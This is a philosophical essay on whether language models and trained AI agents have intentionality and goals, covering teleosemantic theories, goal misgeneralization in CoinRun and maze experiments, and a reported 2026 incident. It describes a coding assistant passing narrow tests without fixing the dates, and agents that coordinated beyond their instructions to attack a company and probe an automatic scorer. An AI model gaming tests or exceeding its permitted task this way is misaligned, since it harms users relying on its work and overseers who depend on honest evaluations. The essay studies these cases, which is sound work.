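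Structure provides a different kind of evidence. After seeing only codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could often supply the right codes for blues, so it seems to have learned how colours relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a match in structure between a model's states and things in the world proves little by itself, because with enough freedom we can match almost any two collections. The match is stronger evidence if the model relies on it to succeed at something.

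The quality of these internal models also varies. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks on games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that networks that do well on existing tests may still have incoherent internal models. A network that predicts most journeys correctly might rely on states that don't form a possible map. We then couldn't identify what those states represent by assuming they work like a good map.

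### Words that already mean something

Grindrod thinks this search for content inside the model is the wrong way to decide whether its words mean anything. He agrees that pre-training doesn't give a model the functions that thoughts need. He also rejects the argument from feedback, because fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and models were already impressive without it. He says it would be odd if such a procedure determined whether a model has intentionality.

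But the size of the procedure doesn't seem to matter. Selection gave penguins' limbs a new function long after the limbs had evolved, and fine-tuning could likewise give a new function to states that pre-training had already produced. Impressive performance doesn't give states content either, as Block's machine showed.

Grindrod proposes that a model's *words* can have meaning because they belong to a language that already exists. He bases one version of this proposal on the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. In Evans's account, the producers of the name "Aristotle" knew him personally and added what they learned to a body of information associated with the name. People today are consumers, who can use the name only because others passed that information on. (Millikan uses the same two words for parts of a system that make and use signals.) Grindrod suggests that language models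 are consumers of every name they use. They can say a great deal about Aristotle, and some models can tell that in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", "Barbara" is a person and "NHS" an organisation.

Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, but it was useful because many people share a name. If a model writes "Barbara was late", something has to determine which Barbara the sentence is about. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle this, but the conversation may end with the model's output.

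His other version uses Millikan's account of words. A word survives because both speakers and hearers benefit when hearers respond to it in a certain way. Its function is to produce that response, and a new use of the word is meaningful if this function helps explain why someone, or something, reproduced it. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't used the sentence, because the sentence's function doesn't help explain the ant's path. Grindrod argues that the function of words does help explain a language model's output, since the model was trained on billions of words and has learned when people use an expression and so, indirectly, what they use it for.

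Grindrod contrasts language models with a simple program that always picks the word that most often follows the previous one. But that program also prints "burned" because people have used the word to talk about fires. If the word's function explains the language model's output, it seems to explain the simple program's output too, though less fully. Grindrod could accept that meaningful use comes in degrees, or require a system to be sensitive to why people use a word.

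Words can be meaningful without a thinker present. A printed timetable gives the train's departure time, though the paper has no states that use the information. Goldstein and Levinstein make the converse point with the example of someone who has plenty of beliefs but recites French sentences phonetically without knowing the language. Whether his words mean anything is a separate question from whether he has a mind. If Grindrod is right, a model's answer about the lake really is about the lake, but this doesn't give the model the kind of intentionality that the claim about agents requires.

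### What makes 550 a credit score?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a score of 550, so her bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes that number a judgement about her and about credit. She couldn't find out by looking at the calculations, since the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever think it depends on the network's history and its relations to its surroundings.

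One of their proposals adapts teleosemantics to explain how a system can apply a property to something, as when SmartCredit classes Lucie as a high risk. Wasps trained to find explosives do something similar when they fly towards things that smell of TNT. On this proposal, an inner state or act counts as applying a property because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. A network needn't resemble a human brain to have states with that function.

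Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for the function without choosing one: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, or the purposes of the people and the system taken together. The choice affects what the score means. SmartCredit learned by matching scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. If those assessors unfairly marked down everyone from Lucie's neighbourhood, a function set by the designers' intentions would make her 550 a false report of her risk, while one set by training alone might make it a true report of what an assessor would have said.

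They suggest choosing the source that would give interpreters the most knowledge. This makes sense for a bank that wants to understand its software. But if what a state represents depends on what interpreters would find useful to say about it, it is hard to see how the state could have intrinsic intentionality.

### Only derived meaning?

Some recent critics think this gives models too much credit. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that the impression of a mind can come from the observer. In a classic experiment, people who watched simple shapes moving on a screen described pursuit and conflict. People also attributed understanding to ELIZA, an early chatbot, based on fairly superficial cues. A model that converses better might only strengthen the illusion.

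This is a good reason not to infer intentionality from conversation, but it doesn't show that models lack it. It is also a weaker objection to evidence from experiments that alter a network's activations. The evidence from Othello-GPT, for example, doesn't depend on whether its lists of moves seem lifelike.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models have only derived intentionality, as part of a case that they can't be morally responsible. He relies on Searle's objection that following rules about symbols isn't understanding, and on Harnad's grounding problem. He adds that training rewards a model for capturing statistical patterns in language, not for grasping meaning or truth. He thinks the same is true of models that also process images, because their text processing tends to dominate what they produce.

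To conclude from this that a model's states are about things only through us, Keshet needs the premise that training can't produce states about things its objective doesn't specify. That seems false as a general principle. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, yet it has produced toads with states about moving prey. The premise is more plausible in cases like the lake, where the texts disagree with the facts and the model is trained to match the texts.

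He also treats derived intentionality as something that outsiders attribute to a system. But a model's states, like the engineered frog's signal, could get their content from people and still have it when nobody interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, accept that a model's states refer to uranium only because people's words do, but they hold that this reference, once established, doesn't need an interpreter.

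Another of Keshet's premises would answer them. He says that a state with intrinsic intentionality must mean something *to the subject* that has it. When a thermometer gives the wrong reading, he says, it malfunctions but isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. Teleosemanticists can't accept this as a general requirement. For Millikan, misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction, and the signal in a frog's visual system can be false whether or not it means anything to the frog.

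Those who think language models represent the world therefore have to reject Keshet's requirement about subjects. They also have to show that training gives some of a model's states functions that depend on how things are, and not just on what people write or approve of. This would be much easier to show if engineers rewarded a model only when a measurement of the lake confirmed its answer, though Keshet could still say that the lake's depth meant nothing to the model.

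## Do trained AI agents have goals?

Pre-training rewards a language model for matching what people wrote, but engineers can also reward a system for the results it achieves. They let it play a game, or give it a computer and a task, and reinforce the behavior that led to good results. A system trained this way often seems to be pursuing a goal, but it is harder to say what the goal is.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by giving it faulty programs and rewarding it whenever its repaired version passes some automatic tests. A customer then asks it to fix the dates in her hotel's booking system. There are at least four candidates for the assistant's goal:

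1. what its designers wanted, which was software that works;
2. what the training signal rewarded, which was passing the tests;
3. what its reinforced behaviour in fact brought about, which was mostly working software, but now and then software that only passed the tests; and
4. what the user has asked for, which is correct dates.

A single good repair can achieve all four goals. But suppose the tests check only three dates, and the assistant writes a program that gets those three right and the rest wrong. The program passes the tests without doing what the designers or the customer wanted. To find out which goal a system pursues, we need situations where it can achieve one without achieving the others. The best-known examples come from a simple video game.

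### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes collecting the coin as the goal of each level, and only collecting it earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

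The agents did sometimes touch the coin, because it was sometimes in their way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

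Langosco and colleagues distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how probable a system's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a path on which the system got stuck after its starting point changed. This test uses only behaviour, so it shows that attributing a goal to the system makes the first path easier to predict, but not that anything in the system represents a goal.

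Perhaps the CoinRun agent did want the coin, but wrongly believed that coins were only at the far right. We can't rule this out by watching it run, but the inside of its network provides some evidence against it. The network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the remaining reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. If the agent wanted coins, we would expect seeing one to affect the estimate.

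When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor seems to have learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall. Since the actor chooses the moves, "going right" better describes what the whole system pursues.

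### What the training history leaves open

The experiment separates the designers' purpose from what the agent learned to do, but it doesn't show which of the two is the agent's goal. We could say the agent's goal is to go right and it succeeds, or that its goal is to get the coin and it fails whenever it runs past one.

Teleosemanticists use a system's history to determine what counts as success. In training, running right took the agent to the end of the level, where it reached the coin and earned 10 points. Those points caused the training program to strengthen the connections that had produced the behaviour. Each step helped to preserve the behaviour, and the coin was at the end of every training level. The history alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level, just as the frog's history didn't distinguish between flies and small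 dark things.

Under the rule the engineers wrote, reaching the end would have earned nothing if the coin had been elsewhere. But the coin was always at the end in training, so what the rule implied about other levels had no effect on the agent and does not show that its goal was the coin. If it did, the same reasoning would show that the goal was the points and not the coin, because touching the coin would have earned nothing if the engineers had given the points for something else.

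The main function-based theories imply different choices among the four candidates. Their defenders didn't write about this agent, so the table applies their theories to it.

| Theory | Candidate it selects | What the CoinRun agent is after |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The designers' purpose or the outcome that training favoured, and sometimes the user's request | The coin, by design; the coin or the end, by training |
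| Papineau | The most immediate outcome that training favoured | Probably getting to the right |
| Shea | An outcome that the system achieves robustly and that training or design stabilised | The coin or the end |
| Dretske | What the training signal rewarded | The coin, while the agent is still learning |
| Butlin | What the training signal rewarded, over a whole episode | Reward, which only the coin brings |

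Neander's theory covers only perception, so it doesn't determine which goal, if any, a trained AI agent has. On the organisational view, the agent has no goals because it doesn't maintain itself.

Dretske's entry treats wanting something as a tendency to learn whatever brings it. This has the odd consequence that an agent stops wanting the coin when its engineers switch off learning, even though it plays exactly as before. Butlin avoids this because he holds that past learning still explains the agent's moves. But he has to say that an agent that runs past a coin is failing at a goal that its present behaviour gives no sign of.

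The user's request appears only in Millikan's row. On her account, a new state can get its function from the mechanism that formed it, as the chameleon's new pattern does. So if training gave the coding assistant the function of forming plans that fit whatever people ask for, its present plan could have the function of correcting the hotel's dates, even though no one had ever rewarded it for that. But if training favoured passing tests whether or not the user got what she wanted, the request would serve only as evidence of which tests to expect.

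More varied training can remove some of the indeterminacy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere. In both cases, going right had not always got the agents the coin during training, so their training history supports the coin as the goal over going right.

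But even when training singles out one goal, an agent may not learn it. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, reaching the cheese was the only goal that fit every reward. Yet the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. If training history determines the mouse's goal, then its goal is to reach the cheese, even though it will often walk past it.

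### Preferences that training never compared

In another of their mazes, the mouse earned rewards by opening chests, and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was almost always worthwhile. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the mouse went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though half were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar task to check that such mice weren't simply lost. In its test levels, a mouse could reach at most three chests, so a fourth key was useless. The number of keys low-scoring mice carried suggested that they were still competent, but were collecting more keys than they could use.

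Training favoured collecting keys as a means to an end, and the mouse came to pursue keys even when they no longer served that end. Langosco and colleagues compare this with humans, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. If eating is one of our goals, although selection favoured it as a means to reproduction, then collecting keys could likewise be a goal of the mouse.

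In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents do when training has left their preferences entirely open. They trained 12 agents, each to find a different object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then gave eight copies of each agent a second stage of training, with a different red or black object for each copy. This gave them 108 agents, including the original 12. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

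An agent that has only ever looked for a red cross has no training that favours a blue cross over a red ring, or the reverse. It might have chosen at random. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Suppose the blue cross scores 1 more than the red ring, which scores 1 more than a black diamond. The agent should choose the cross over the ring about 73 percent of the time, the ring over the diamond just as often, and the cross over the diamond about 88 percent of the time. If it usually chose the diamond over the cross while still preferring the cross to the ring and the ring to the diamond, no set of scores would fit its choices. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. They then used the scores to predict which object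 the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, and were right 89.73 percent of the time.

So the agents had fairly coherent preferences that nobody had given them and that no reward had required. These preferences depended on how the networks learned. The agents mostly went by shape, so they would tend to choose the blue cross over the red ring. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a yellow line, it went by colour. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The rewards in both experiments favoured neither shape nor colour.

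Agents also kept old preferences after new training. An agent trained to find diamonds and then crosses still valued diamonds more than it would have without the first stage. This is awkward for philosophers who count only recent selection, because the second stage did not favour diamonds. When the two objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could leave the agent with quite different preferences, even though training had rewarded the same two objects.

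Brown and Young could nevertheless predict much of this from an agent's training by modelling how a few hidden values change at each stage. An agent's history can therefore explain what it pursues even when it doesn't pursue the outcome that was rewarded. Teleosemantic theories tend to assume that if an agent's history explains what it pursues, then it pursues the rewarded outcome. Defenders of these theories could still insist that only the rewarded outcome counts as the goal, but then knowing the goal would often be little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

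### From predicting words to finishing tasks

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text aren't agents. In training, a model's guess has no effect on which word comes next, so it can't learn to choose one word for the sake of what follows. Its words become part of its next input only when people use it, which makes it look as if it is working towards the end of a sentence. Butlin argues that a model can choose words for their later effects only if its outputs changed its later inputs in training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences. Looking ahead to likely sentences isn't enough if the model does so only to predict the next word better.

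Many systems now have further training that meets both conditions. Brown and Young list reinforcement learning from "verifiable rewards" among the usual stages, which means that the reward depends on something that can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose the coding assistant works on one fault eight times. In four attempts, it begins by writing a small test that reproduces the fault, and three of these succeed. In the other four, it starts editing straight away, and only one succeeds. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.5. Suppose the training program adjusts the probability of each step in proportion to how far its attempt did better or worse than average. The adjustments to the two opening steps then add up to

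reproduce the fault first: 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1
edit straight away: 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1.

Training makes the assistant more likely to reproduce the fault, even though that step earns no reward itself, because of what it makes possible later. This method resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. By his own criterion, then, the assistant trained on long tasks is an agent, although the model that only predicts text still isn't.

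A model trained only to give single replies that people like is a less clear case. If each word is an output, every word changes the next input and the reward depends on the whole reply, so the model may already qualify. If the whole reply is one output, the model is more like a program choosing a lever on a slot machine. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of some translation systems, which suggests counting the whole reply as one output. The coding assistant qualifies either way, because between outputs it receives error messages and test results that depend on what it has just done.

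However, some of what the assistant does may not be action. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of its outputs. The assistant may greet the customer politely because people in its pre-training texts did, but reproduce the fault because doing so led to success.

### Agents that tried to fool a scorer

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

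Each agent was told to break into a test program alone, using one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and looked for ways to get a passing result anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack that seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody had assigned them this goal. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills, the instructions ruled out other methods, and the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

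The agents also seem to have mistakenly thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they kept working on the problem for days. It is hard to explain why without saying that they represented the scorer as doing something it didn't do. This makes the case better evidence of intentionality than an agent that only runs to the right, because we can explain that agent's running without mentioning any error.

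This is weaker evidence about what the agents' goal was. The most obvious candidate is passing their own tasks, but some agents risked failing those tasks in experiments that would help the others. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they believed their own attempts were already spoiled. One researcher said that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents, and METR notes that agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions. If so, some may have been doing what they thought they had been asked to do, treating other agents as they would a user.

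METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and without knowing that, we can't use a theory that derives goals from training to decide among these possibilities. Because the transcripts were so long, METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. METR also had transcripts only from agents that used the main message board, so its findings don't cover the tens of thousands of other agents in the tests. The case shows that neither the designers' purposes nor the instructions are enough to predict what such agents will pursue, but it doesn't show that the agents in the tests had a lasting goal that they would take into another task.

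### Are these goals still imposed?

Fourie, who compared AI systems to a bed, would deny that these agents had ends of their own. He uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to explain aims that nobody assigned. A bed needs a strong frame to hold a sleeper, even if no one cares about the frame for its own sake. Similarly, a system that has to earn a pass may have to find out how the scorer works. Fourie adds that chance combinations of training, requests and surroundings can produce behaviour that the imposed end didn't require. One example could be the agents' discovery that they could leave messages in a shared software store.

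This explains the attack on the scorer better than it explains CoinRun. Running past the coin isn't a necessary means to getting it, so Fourie would have to attribute it to chance. It was an accident that the training levels didn't separate the coin from the end of the level. But the resulting system steers round obstacles towards the right in level after level, and the designers hadn't imposed that goal on it. Fourie can still say that the goal came from training. That makes it external in origin, as a sheepdog's herding partly is, but it doesn't make it someone else's goal, because nobody else had it.

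Keshet objects that a language model doesn't choose anything. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a random procedure picks one. Running it twice may give two different answers, but randomness doesn't make either answer the model's own. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select among them. In his view, they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score and don't recognise reasons as reasons.

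He is right that randomness isn't choice, but it doesn't rule out choice, and engineers can remove it by always taking the most probable word. Sampling also plays a part in training, though he says it doesn't. He describes models as learning by predicting the next word of existing texts, but in reinforcement learning the system also tries out its own samples, and the results change what it does later, much as a bird pecks at random and learns which pecks bring food.

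Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility. He thinks an agent can be morally responsible only if it is committed to its actions and regards them as its own. A bird presumably fails this test and still has goals, and the same could be true of the coding assistant.

### Which kind of agent?

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes several other recent accounts of agency, with weaker or different requirements than Keshet's. Christian List counts anything as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He includes firms and courts, because we couldn't make sense of what they do otherwise. By that standard, the AI systems in METR's report have a good claim to be agents, and perhaps so does the group they formed, since it divided up work and assigned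 tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not agents, because on their account an agent must set its own boundaries and norms, as living things do.

Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A company, for example, can sign a contract whether or not it has a mind. He thinks the law may have to consider a similar status for AI systems when no particular person is responsible for what they do. That might be sensible, but we couldn't infer from that status whether a system has goals.

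Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whom Fourie also discusses, describe systems by their degrees of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* adds that developers can adjust such features, for example by limiting a system's memory so that it doesn't keep a plan for long. On this approach, how much of each feature a trained system has matters more than whether it is an agent.

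Tools and long tasks make a considerable difference to how a system scores on Dung's five dimensions of agency. He notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, and that a language model that only produces text has no efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. The coding assistant still needs a request to start, but it can then work for hours and change the booking system itself. It would also score higher on planning if it had learned to reproduce a fault in order to repair it later.

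The CoinRun agent scores higher on autonomy than one might expect. Dung says that a highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it, and going right is one of those. If autonomy is independence from the designer, an oversight by the agent's trainers can make it more autonomous, because the independence doesn't have to be useful or intended.

Dung's last dimension is acting for reasons, and the CoinRun agent shows no sign of the reflection he associates with it. The agents in METR's report wrote that the attack was outside their task, considered what the others would gain, and joined in. This reads like weighing reasons and acting on them, but whether it was depends on whether the written reasoning helped produce their actions. To test this, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether the agents still joined.
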